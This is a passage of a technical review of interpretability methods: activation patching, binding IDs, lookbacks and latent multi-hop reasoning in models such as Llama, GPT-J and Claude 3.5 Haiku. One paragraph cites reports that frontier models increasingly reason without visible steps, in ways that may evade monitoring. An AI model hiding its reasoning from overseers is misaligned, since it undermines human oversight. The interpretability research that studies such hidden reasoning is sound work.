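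On sentences in which GPT-2 small has to complete a span of years, the position-aware circuits still needed orders of magnitude fewer connections than ordinary circuits to match the full model's predictions about as well. Haklay and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the schemas. Without any information about GPT-2, it put all four digits of the starting year in one span. When they gave it the tokens that most influenced GPT-2's output, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-designed schema did, and small circuits became more accurate.

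The method requires every prompt to have its spans in the same order, so "The capital of France is" and "Given France, its capital is" need separate analyses. This makes it harder to test whether results for a relation hold across wordings. Haklay and colleagues studied names, years and pronouns, so the improvement for recalled facts is still unmeasured.

### Answers with several tokens

Scoring only the first token of an answer cannot distinguish answers that start with the same token, so a patch that changes "New York" to "New Orleans" would appear to do nothing. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes two ways to score longer answers. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Let P be the unpatched model's distribution and P′ the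 patched model's.

Next-token patching goes through the expected answer one token at a time. At each step it supplies the correct earlier tokens and compares the two predictions:

next-token score = Σᵢ KL( P(tᵢ | prompt, correct earlier tokens) ‖ P′(tᵢ | prompt, correct earlier tokens) )

Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of all possible answers of that length:

joint-token score = KL( P(t₁ … tₙ | prompt) ‖ P′(t₁ … tₙ | prompt) )

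For two tokens, the joint score equals the divergence at the first token plus the average divergence at the second, taken over every possible first token and weighted by its probability under the normal model.

The two scores can disagree when the model prefers a different form of the answer from the dataset's. Suppose the prompt is "The predecessor of George W. Bush was", the dataset expects "William Clinton", and the normal model starts with "Bill" 80 percent of the time and "William" 20 percent. After either name, "Clinton" has a probability of 0.9 and another surname has 0.1. A patch leaves the first-name probabilities unchanged but swaps the two surname probabilities after one of the first names. The divergence after that name is 0.9 · ln 9 − 0.1 · ln 9 = 1.76.

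| The patch changes the surname after | Next-token score | Joint-token score |
|---|---|---|
| "William" | 1.76 | 0.2 × 1.76 = 0.35 |
| "Bill" | 0 | 0.8 × 1.76 = 1.41 |

The next-token score covers only what the model predicts after "William", so it misses a patch that would ruin most of the model's actual answers. However, it takes much less compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an exact joint score for a three-token answer requires the model's prediction after each of ten billion two-token beginnings, so researchers have to approximate the joint score. Sun used the next-token score in the experiments on addition.

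Neither score shows whether a patch produced the intended answer, because both measure only how far the output moved. After a relation transplant, it is more useful to calculate the probability of the complete intended answer in the patched run:

log P′(answer) = Σᵢ log P′(tᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer)

Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so the change in an answer's probability from the unpatched run is easier to interpret than the probability itself. When an answer has several accepted forms, such as "Bill Clinton" and "William Clinton", their probabilities also need to be added together.

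A patch also affects later answer tokens less directly than the first. The model predicts the first token from the last position of the prompt, where the researcher inserted the relation state. It predicts the second from the position of the first answer token, which is not patched, so the inserted state can affect that prediction only through attention and the choice of first token. The patch could therefore produce the correct first token but not the rest of the answer.

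### How a model links entities to attributes in the prompt

A model doesn't need to recall a fact that is written in the prompt, but it must track which attribute belongs to which entity, which researchers call binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied binding with prompts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked where one of them lives.

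They proposed that the model marks both members of each pair with the same binding ID. Alice and France might share ID 0, and Bob and Thailand ID 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the attribute with Bob's ID. They also proposed that the ID is a vector added to the word's own content:

state of attribute a in pair k = f(a) + b(k)

To test this in LLaMA-30B, they estimated the difference between b(1) and b(0) by averaging over many prompts. They then swapped the IDs by adding this difference to one country's state and subtracting it from the other's. If the account is right, the model should place Alice in Bangkok.

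| Exchanged IDs | Correct answers about the first person | Correct answers about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging both restored the original pairs, so accuracy returned. Random vectors had almost no effect. Changing the encoded positions of the people or countries also had little effect, which suggested that the model used the IDs rather than the words' places in the text.

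This is good evidence for binding IDs in prompts with two pairs. It also complicates the search for a relation state, because the state at "France" contains a link to Alice that exists only in this prompt. A researcher who copies that state elsewhere also copies the link.

### Lookbacks

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how a model uses such links to retrieve an answer. Most of their published detail comes from Llama-3-70B, which is larger than the models in most patching studies, but they also tested models with 14 and 405 billion parameters. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one character believes a container holds.

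They call the mechanism a lookback. The model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to information the model may need later, such as the name of a drink. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the pointer matches the address, attention brings the stored information forward to that token.

One experiment distinguishes a pointer to the answer from the answer itself. The receiver story mentions beer and then coffee, and its correct answer is coffee. The donor story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so its correct answer is tea, which comes first. Patching the final token after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 test cases. Patching it in layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", the correct answer to neither prompt. At that depth, the state seems to specify "the first drink", and the model looks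 up whichever drink came first in the receiver.

Request patching, which transplants the model's state at a question into another story, similarly goes from moving the question to moving the answer. But moving the question is enough to get the right answer only when the new story contains just one item of the requested type. If it contains two drinks, the model has to select one, and the transplanted state may already contain that selection. The model would then give the wrong drink if the new story introduces the characters in a different order.

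Lookbacks can also hide from patches at a single site. In another test, the receiver story stated that one character could not see the other's actions, so the right answer was "unknown". In the donor story the character could see them. Prakash and colleagues patched every token of the sentence about visibility, every token of the question and answer prompt, or both groups:

| Patched tokens | Layers where the patch changed the answer |
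|---|---|
| Visibility sentence | 10–23 |
| Question and answer prompt | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onward |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone, although each covered many tokens. Prakash and colleagues suggest that in these layers the address is in the sentence and the pointer is in the later tokens, so replacing only one leaves them mismatched. This is a strong positive interaction, and a heat map of separate patches would show a gap in layers where the model is still using the information.

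### A grid of entities and relations

Binding IDs distinguish entities, but a longer text may also give several relations for each one. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studied texts in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. It numbered the people and relations by order of introduction, so Berlin has the label (2, 2), for the second person and second relation.

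They searched the hidden states at the attributes, such as "Berlin", for directions that predicted these two numbers. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, a linear map with two to five components predicted both almost perfectly. They used layer 15 in their main experiments. When they plotted the states along the two strongest directions, the points formed a rough grid, with the person changing along one direction and the relation along the other.

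An indirect question tested whether the model uses this grid. The prompt gave "Sean to Perm" as an example and asked for the matching answer for Jose, so the model had to infer that the relation was the current home. Shifting the example's state by one step in the relation direction lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the answer for the next relation. Shifts in the person direction and at the final token had the corresponding effects. Large disturbances within the subspace reduced accuracy, while equivalent disturbances in random directions had little effect. The published results for the one-step shifts are changes in logits, which do not show how often the model's answer changed.

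This is closer to an isolated relation than a binding ID is, because a researcher can change the relation's number without changing the person's. But the number depends on the text. "Lives in" could be the second relation in one story and the first in another, so a state that stores only the number would select different relations in the two stories. However, the subspace holds more than order, since attributes also had similar states when their relations had similar meanings.

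Dai and colleagues found that the grid persisted across 13 patterns of text, including some in which people had different sets of relations. The map explained about 95 percent of the variation in the numbers. A map learned from one topic often worked less well on another, but adding an average shift between the topics improved it. These tests used synthetic text. In a collection of real documents, Dai and colleagues could identify the same signal when the samples resembled the training examples, though they acknowledge that the model may also use other cues.

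### From two facts to twenty

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that other cues become important as the number of facts grows. They designed prompts in which each possible cue leads to a different answer after a patch.

| Place in the list | Receiver | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
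| Question about | Tim | Ann |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the final token's state from the donor to the receiver, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. If the state encodes a position, it points to the second item and the model outputs "jam". If it encodes the name Ann, which they call the lexical cue, the model looks up Ann in the receiver and outputs "ale". A third cue, which they call reflexive, points directly to the word "pie".

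The one-way flow of attention explains why the model uses a reflexive pointer. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because "tea" comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model can use a pointer to "Tim" that it stored at "tea". Gur-Arieh and colleagues also checked that this pointer was not the finished answer. They used a donor whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the receiver. Patching at the chosen layer did not produce "cod", but patching one layer later did.

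With 20 facts, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20 percent of Gemma-2-2b's answers, and many other answers came from nearby places in the list. Answers there depended more on the lexical and reflexive cues, and which of the two mattered more depended on whether the question asked for the first or last item in each fact. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed this pattern on two tasks, and two of them showed it on all ten tasks.

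Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the cues in a formula for the score of the item at place i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the places in the list that the positional, lexical and reflexive cues point to. N is a bell curve centered on i_P, with a width σ that depends on i_P. Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w are fitted to the model's behavior, and those for the lexical and reflexive cues also vary with place in the list. The formula's predicted probabilities scored 0.95 for similarity to those of Gemma-2-2b, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the positional cue alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for giving every item the same probability.

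Studies with two or three facts had found that position was enough, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues agree for such short lists, but this account does not extend to longer ones. A state transplanted into a prompt with many facts can contain pointers to three different places, and the answer depends on which pointer is strongest. Testing only prompts in which all three point to the same place would make the transplant look much cleaner than it is.

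### Measured effects of length and number of facts

Adding facts usually lengthens the text, so either the number of facts or the length could cause a decline. To separate the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the patches in Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-7B with every number of facts from 3 to 20. The positional cue in the middle of the list weakened as they added facts. They then padded the shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of the 20-fact list. The results stayed close to those without filler, so the number of facts mattered more than length over this range.

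In Gemma-2-2b, the balance between the cues was fairly stable when filler made the text ten times as long, but it changed with about 10,000 tokens of filler. The lexical cue weakened, and answers at or near the indicated position became slightly more common. Position had almost no precise effect in the first half of the list, except for the first item. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. The evidence on very long prompts comes from one small model and one task.

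These experiments measure which cue determines the answer after a patch. Every fact in a list expresses the same relation, so they don't test how often a transplanted relation works as the context grows. Dai and colleagues varied the relations but didn't extend their texts to thousands of tokens. An experiment on relations could combine the two designs by separately varying the number of entities, the number of relations and the amount of filler, and recording how often the model applies the donor's relation to the right entity.

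Sun compared addition circuits across number lengths by scoring about 79,000 connections in Gemma-2-2b for each of 64 length combinations, from one to eight digits. The combinations formed about five groups when two sets of scores were counted as equivalent if their rank correlation was at least 0.6. Adding a one-digit number to an eight-digit number fell into a different group from adding a two-digit number to an eight-digit number. At a threshold of 0.4 there was only one group, so the circuits overlapped considerably. Still, a circuit found at one length may not best describe how the model adds at another.

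*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a loosely analogous result in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer for tables. The researchers could completely restore a prediction from one token when they evaluated one row, but not from any single token when they averaged over 64 rows.

### What longer prompts probably change

Other effects of length follow from how patching works, although their size in long prompts is less certain. The most predictable is an increase in compute. In Llama-3-8B, a prompt of 8,000 tokens has 256,000 hidden states, 1,600 times as many as "The capital of France is". Each run also processes 1,600 times as many tokens, so patching every state takes roughly 2.5 million times as much compute.

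Computing time is likely to become a problem long before the statistical correction for scanning many states does. If no state had an effect, the highest score would average about 2.7 standard errors above zero with 160 states and about 4.6 with 256,000. With 500 prompt pairs, the same increase in states would widen the margin in Asiaee's simplest correction from 0.094 to 0.127.

Patching only the final token avoids most of this computation. The number of states to test stays at 32, and the earlier positions don't change, so the researcher can store and reuse their results. This makes final-token experiments practical in long prompts, but they can't show where in the text the fact came from.

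The number of connections between positions grows even faster. In each attention head, information can pass between 15 pairs of positions in a five-token prompt and 32 million pairs in an 8,000-token prompt. Sparser attention could reduce the search. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that left only about 0.4 percent of attention links active in Llama 3.2 1B. With a context window of 8,192 tokens, the sparse model found hidden items about as often as a normally trained version (91.9 against 91.8 percent on one test, and 92.2 against 92.5 on another), but the experiment did not trace how it found them. The paper calls interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge.

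Long documents also repeat facts. If a text states three times that Ann loves ale, corrupting one copy leaves two intact, and the answer may not change. Restoring one copy in a corrupted text can also fail to bring back the original answer. If the corruption was a matched swap, the other two copies now state that Ann loves jam, which contradicts the restored copy. The researcher should therefore change all the copies together before concluding that none of them matters. Paraphrases make this harder, because a search for the exact words will miss them.

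Inserting text into one prompt but not the other also shifts every later token. The shift may do limited harm, since Feng and Steinhardt found that moving the encoded positions had little effect with two pairs. Inserting another fact is riskier because it changes which item is second or third, and the experiments on lookbacks and lists show that models use this order. When comparing a short prompt with a long one, it makes sense to add filler without new facts and keep the existing facts in the same order. Adding facts should be a separate test.

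To begin searching a long prompt, a researcher could patch whole sentences or paragraphs, then divide the most effective one into smaller parts. Halving the text repeatedly would narrow 8,000 tokens to one in 13 steps, but only if a single place determines the answer. If the prompt contains two copies of a fact, one in each half, corrupting either half may have no effect. Patching the relevant sentence may also have no effect when the model uses a lookback, unless the question's tokens are changed too. Testing each large section both alone and together with the question would catch some of these cases before the search discards the relevant text.

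## Questions that chain several relations without written steps

Completing "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires knowing that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call each relation in such a chain a hop, and the unstated entity that links the hops, here Texas, the bridge entity. A model that answers "Austin" immediately hasn't written "Texas" first, so if it uses Texas at all, it does so in its hidden states. Such unwritten steps matter more now because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). For example, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models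 solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

Chained questions also make relations harder to study. A relation such as "capital of" has to be applied to a subject that doesn't appear in the prompt, and a second relation is active in the same few layers.

### What a hop-by-hop account predicts

The simplest account is that the model recalls the two facts one after the other:

1. In early layers, the state at "Dallas" comes to encode Texas. This is possible because "the state containing" comes before "Dallas".
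2. In middle layers, attention carries Texas to the final token, "is".
3. In later layers, the model applies "capital of" to Texas, and the final token comes to encode Austin.

If this is right, Texas should become readable at the word "Dallas" in an earlier layer than the one where Austin becomes readable at the word "is". Replacing the model's representation of Texas with that of California should also change the answer to "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentions Dallas.

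The main alternative is a shortcut in which the model associates Dallas and the word "capital" directly with Austin, perhaps because they often occur together in its training text. Texas could still be represented in the hidden states, but changing that representation would not affect the answer.

An ordinary patch can't separate these accounts. Suppose a researcher replaces the state at "Dallas" with the complete state at "Oakland" from a matching prompt. The answer "Sacramento" would fit both the hop-by-hop account and a shortcut from Oakland to Sacramento. A better patch changes only the bridge entity in the subject's state.

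### Reading the two hops

Early studies mostly looked for signs of each hop in the hidden states. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 two-hop prompts. For the first hop, they converted the hidden state at the end of a description such as "the state containing Dallas" into scores for words, then checked whether the bridge entity, "Texas", scored higher than when the description was about another city. At the best layer, the bridge entity scored higher for 71 percent of prompts in the smallest model and 78 percent in the largest, compared with 50 percent by chance.

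For the second hop, they moved the same state x slightly in the direction that most increases the bridge entity's score:

new state = x + α · gradient of the bridge entity's score

The test checked whether a very small α brought the model's prediction closer to its prediction for "The capital of Texas is". It did for 64, 65 and 61 percent of prompts in the three models, so model size did not help with this hop. The test measures only the direction of the change, which may be far too small to alter an answer.

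Both hops succeeded together for up to 46 percent of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 25 percent, but the hops' separate success rates would give about 45 percent even if the two successes were unrelated (0.71 × 0.64). The combined figure therefore adds little evidence that the hops work together, although the rate was much higher than average for some types of question.

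Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tried to remove shortcuts first. They dropped a question if the model still answered it correctly without the subject ("The capital of the state is") or without the first relation ("The capital of Dallas is"). The Dallas question might well be dropped, since a model could easily complete "The capital of Dallas is" with "Austin".

They then read hidden states with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a state into a separate prompt and has the model generate a description of it. The prompt contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder that receives the state. The table shows the average layer at which each entity first became readable, for questions the model answered correctly.

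| Model | Layers in the model | Bridge entity at the subject | Bridge entity at the final token | Answer at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |

In all six models tested, the bridge entity appeared at the subject before the answer appeared at the final token, as expected under the hop-by-hop account. But in three of the six, including both Llama 3 models, the answer appeared at the final token before the bridge entity did. These models may use the bridge entity at the final token without encoding it there in a form that Patchscopes can decode.

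Biran and colleagues also tested whether information passes from the subject to the final token, by blocking attention between them and by reading the final token's states and updates. At least one of these tests was positive for 78 to 97 percent of the correctly answered questions. Some of the tests detect the bridge entity specifically, but blocking attention does not. A model that takes a shortcut also needs information from "Dallas", so losing the answer after a block does not show that the model passed on "Texas".

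### Replacing the bridge entity

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran the more specific test on the Dallas question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that uses 30 million features, many of which a person can label, and then traced how these features influence one another. The resulting diagram showed a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin, with shortcut reasoning alongside it.

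They then intervened in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it output something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features recorded from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that the bridge entity can control the answer. It also shows "capital of" working on a subject that appears nowhere in the prompt, which is a demanding test of whether the relation is isolated. It is weaker evidence about how much the model normally relies on Texas, because the intervention pushes features to negative multiples of their usual values, and a change that strong could override a shortcut that contributes a lot in an ordinary run. Some replacements that were not US states needed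 an even stronger push. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those successes.

A complementary test keeps the bridge entity the same but takes its state from a different prompt. For example, the donor prompt could be about Houston, which is also in Texas. If the model represents Texas consistently, the answer should stay "Austin". This result would be ambiguous with real cities, because the model may associate Houston directly with Austin.

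In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities. They also trained it on 273,600 two-hop chains built from only 95 percent of the facts, so the other 5 percent appeared only as single facts.

In this model, the bridge entity was clearly readable by layer 5, where the answer also began to emerge. At that layer, Zhang and colleagues replaced the bridge entity's state with a state for the same entity from a different fact. They also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question that had a different answer, so the right answer could come only from the inserted bridge entity. Replacing the bridge entity's state with random noise lowered accuracy, which confirmed that the model depended on that state.

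Early in training, the patch usually failed, even though the model had already memorized its training chains. Later the patch began to work with donor facts that had appeared in chains, and accuracy on new chains of such facts rose at about the same time. The patch then began to work with facts the model had seen only on their own, and accuracy on chains starting with those facts rose too. This timing suggests that the model generalizes once it represents a bridge entity the same way across contexts. However, a small model trained on so many explicit chains may differ considerably from one trained on ordinary text.

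### Why a model can know both facts and still fail

Language models often fail to combine facts that they can recall separately. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a collection of questions with two to four hops. Their counts give the following accuracy on questions for which the model could answer every hop separately:

| Hops | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
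|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% of 531 | 59% of 1,029 |
| 3 | 27% of 499 | 41% of 807 |
| 4 | 19% of 220 | 41% of 672 |

One explanation is that the model identifies the bridge entity too late. If early layers store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, that fact is of little use once the computation has passed them. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They recorded a state in a later layer, then reran the same prompt with that state inserted at the same position in an earlier layer, so that the model could apply its early layers to it.

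Back-patching produced the right answer for 32 to 66 percent of the questions the models had answered wrongly, depending on the model and position. But Biran and colleagues counted a question as fixed if any pair of source and target layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some successes may be luck. Still, the successful pairs clustered in plausible places. At the final token in Llama 2 13B, for example, moving a state from a high layer to a low one worked best. The result shows that a useful pair often exists, but not that anyone could pick it in advance. Biran and colleagues do not present back-patching as a practical way to answer questions.

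Their timing data give the explanation mixed support. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at layer 11.9 on average for wrong answers and 8.9 for right ones. In three of the six models, however, the difference was half a layer or less, and in two of those three the entity appeared earlier, on average, for wrong answers.

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) found a more specific problem with a different word order, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is". Because "mother" comes before "spouse", the late-layer states at its position already favor Maria, the bridge entity. When the final token draws on those states near the end of the network, few layers remain to apply "spouse". The transfer then raises the score of "Maria" more than that of the right answer, "Leopold".

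They compared three candidate answers for 568 such questions in Llama 2 7B. The right answer ranked highest in 52.3 percent of cases and the bridge entity in 42.4 percent. In the remaining 5.3 percent, the model favored the answer that results from skipping the first relation, such as Mozart's own spouse. Every entity in these questions was a person, which makes the candidates easy to confuse. The model may be less likely to answer "Dallas's state's capital is" with the bridge entity, because "Texas" is the wrong type of answer.

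Back attention, their remedy, is an added component that lets a lower layer attend to the states that higher layers produced in a first pass. The model then runs again with the result added to the lower layer's input. If h_low is the lower layer's input and h_high the states from higher layers, the added vector is

B = softmax( h_low W_Q (h_high W_K)ᵀ / √d ) h_high W_V W_O

The W matrices are new parameters learned by fine-tuning, and d is the size of the query and key vectors. In Llama 3 8B, adding back attention at layer 6 raised accuracy on two-hop questions from 11.5 to 47.8 percent. For the Mozart question, back attention learned to bring states from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" back to layer 6 at the final token. This fits the idea that the information arrives too late. But the 11.5 percent figure is for the model before fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from training on the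 task. Back attention also changes the model, so it cannot show what the original model did.

Zhang and colleagues propose that the later layers never learn to use some facts in a chain. When their small model answers a single question about a capital, the answer is already present at the relation's position by layer 5, and the later layers only convert it into an output. In a chain, those layers have to apply "capital of" to an internal state for the bridge entity. They learn to do this only for facts that occur as the second hop of a training chain, and accuracy on chains that use other facts this way stayed near chance.

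Two changes to the model support this explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on the single facts, presented as hidden states instead of words, and accuracy on the failing chains rose without any new two-hop examples. They also trained a model in which the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, so that the same layers process both words and internal results. Its accuracy was 97 percent when only the second fact was new to chains and 84 percent when both were. With natural-language facts from Wikidata, the figures were 79 and 66 percent.

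These explanations are compatible. Back-patching, back attention and shared layers all let the model apply its early layers' processing to a result that it would otherwise have only in later layers.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Liu and colleagues challenge the order of events in the hop-by-hop account. They applied Patchscopes to correctly answered MQuAKE questions and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity was readable.

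| Model | Hops | First bridge entity at the subject | Answer at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer was readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. A model that worked strictly hop by hop would have to identify the first bridge entity before it reached the final answer.

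The averages show this reversal in only one of the six rows, and it depends on how strictly the researchers filter the generated descriptions. Keeping only the 10% of descriptions most similar to the question reduced the gap from 1.37 layers to 0.78 or 0.17, depending on how they applied the filter. The averages can also mislead because each covers only the questions for which its entity was readable.

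A count of individual questions is better evidence. In Llama 3 8B, the answer appeared before the first bridge entity in 37 percent of two-hop questions, 46 percent of three-hop questions and 70 percent of four-hop questions. Liu and colleagues' description of two-hop questions as showing no inversion is therefore true only of the average. The counts include only questions for which both entities were readable (116 of 275 for four hops).

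### Use, shortcut or guess

When an answer is readable early, the model may be using it to choose its output, or may have reached the answer through a shortcut that skips one or more hops. Patchscopes may also have produced the right name by chance.

There is a serious possibility that early successes are due to chance, because the method takes the earliest success from many attempts. With 32 target layers and three samples for each, the hidden state from one layer gets 96 descriptions. If each had a 1 percent chance of naming the right entity by luck, and these chances were independent, at least one would succeed 62 percent of the time. Lucky guesses are most likely for common answers, such as large countries. The filters remove descriptions unrelated to the question, but they may keep a plausible guess. A useful control would measure how early and how often "Sacramento" appears in descriptions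 from the Dallas prompt. If it appears about as early and as often as "Austin", the early hidden states specify little more than that the answer is a state capital.

Liu and colleagues used noising to test whether models use an early answer at the end of the prompt. They inserted single states from a run with a noisy subject into an intact run. In GPT-J, changing early states at the last few tokens did more harm than changing them at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject. Liu and colleagues conclude that the early answer can act as an intuition-like signal, with more influence in weaker models and on longer chains.

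But the two kinds of evidence come from different models. Llama 3 8B has the clear inversion on four-hop questions but weak effects at the last tokens, while GPT-J has strong effects there but no inversion in its averages. GPT-J's four-hop results also come from only 42 questions. Even in GPT-J, a strong effect shows only that the early states carry useful information from the subject, which may not be the answer. The experiments therefore don't show that the early answer in Llama 3 produces its output.

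Shortcuts remain plausible. Liu and colleagues kept questions for which the model knew every single fact, but knowing the facts does not mean using them. A model asked for the continent of the country containing the state containing Dallas could say "North America" because Dallas is an American city, without working through the chain. Liu and colleagues describe recall as a mixture of routes:

P(answer) = sum over routes of P(route) × P(answer given that route)

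One route goes hop by hop and another goes directly to the answer. This description makes sense for a model that does both, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to on the Dallas question. However, the experiments do not estimate the probability of each route, so the formula can fit almost any order of events. Liu and colleagues also reinterpret back-patching as strengthening early recall of the answer. Back-patching should help under either this explanation or the original one, so its success does not show which is correct.

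### Isolating one relation in a chain

When a question has a single relation, a transplant works in the middle layers because the relation controls the final token well before the subject does. A chain of relations removes much of this gap. In Llama 3 8B, Biran and colleagues found the answer at the final token at layer 13.5 on average and the bridge entity at layer 14.3. A state from that depth may hold the relation "capital of", the bridge entity Texas and the answer Austin.

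The two relations can also share the final token, so a successful transplant may have moved either or both. Suppose the donor is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the receiver is "The currency of the country containing Nuremberg is". Patching the final token could have these results:

| Answer | What the patch probably moved |
|---|---|
| The euro | Nothing that changes the answer, or only "state containing" |
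| Berlin | "Capital of", which the model applied to Germany |
| Munich | Both relations, which the model applied to Nuremberg |
| Austin | Texas and "capital of", or the finished answer |

A patch that moved only "state containing" would go unnoticed, because Nuremberg's state, Bavaria, also uses the euro. A receiver prompt about something that differs between Bavaria and Germany, such as the head of government, would reveal it.

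On the hop-by-hop account, "Berlin" is the most likely sign of success, because the hidden state at "Nuremberg" would already encode Germany and the final token would need to apply only "capital of". "State containing" would then be applied at "Dallas", where its effect is mixed with the subject. Reversing the word order, as in "Dallas's state's capital is", puts each relation at its own position after the subject, but Yu and colleagues found that models often stop at the bridge entity with this order.

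If the model takes a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, changing the hidden state that carries "state containing" may do nothing, even if the researcher has found the right hidden state. It therefore makes sense to first change the word "state" to "country" in the prompt. "The capital of the country containing Dallas is" should give "Washington". If the model still answers "Austin", it is ignoring the first relation, and a failed patch does not show where that relation is.

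### Failures of the model and failures of the method

If a model completes "The capital of Texas is" and "The state containing Dallas is" correctly but gets the combined question wrong, the error is the model's, even if it answers "Texas". Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity (Texas in this example) at the subject in 41 to 78 percent of wrongly answered questions, so models often identify it but do not reach the right answer.

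If the model answers "Austin" but Patchscopes cannot find Austin at the final token, the method has failed, since the model predicts its answer from that position. This happened for 14 to 29 percent of correctly answered questions. Patchscopes also found no bridge entity at the subject in 25 to 54 percent of correctly answered questions. These cases are harder to interpret, because either the method missed the entity or the model answered without using it.

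A failed swap is ambiguous too. If replacing Texas with California leaves "Austin" in place, the patch may have been too weak or in the wrong layer, or the model may have used a shortcut. To help tell these apart, a researcher can first confirm that the same California patch produces "Sacramento" in a prompt such as "The capital of this state is", where no shortcut from Dallas competes with it. Back-patching also needs a check. Choosing a pair of layers on one set of questions and testing it on another would show how many wrong answers back-patching can correct without trying hundreds of pairs on each question.

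## Reasoning that is written out step by step

A model can also answer the Dallas question by writing its steps first, as in "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin." Researchers call such text a chain of thought. The bridge entity, Texas, then appears in the text, where the model can read it back. This makes the hops easier to tell apart, but changing one step can change everything the model writes after it.

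### What changes when the model writes

After predicting a token, the model adds it to the text and starts again from the first layer. When it writes "Texas", a result from its late layers becomes input to its early layers, which can process Texas as if the prompt had named it. This avoids a problem with unwritten reasoning, where the model may identify the bridge entity in too late a layer to use it.

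Writing out the steps also gives each relation its own token position. If the model numbers its steps, it predicts the first entity at the end of "Step 1:" and the next one at the end of "Step 2:". A researcher could patch the activations at the colon after "Step 2" to change "capital of" after the model has applied "state containing". Most experiments on written reasoning patch the results of steps. They test whether the model uses a result such as Texas, but not whether one of its hidden states contains "capital of" alone.

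After patching a step, the researcher has to decide what happens to the rest of the text. Suppose the model has written "Step 1: Texas", and the researcher replaces the states at "Texas" with states for California. If the model continues freely, it may write "Step 2: Sacramento" and give that as its answer. If the researcher keeps the original continuation, the text still contains "Step 2: Austin", and the model will probably repeat it. With m as the chosen measure, the two effects are

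effect with free continuation = m(patched run, new text) − m(original run)

effect with fixed continuation = m(patched run, original text) − m(original run)

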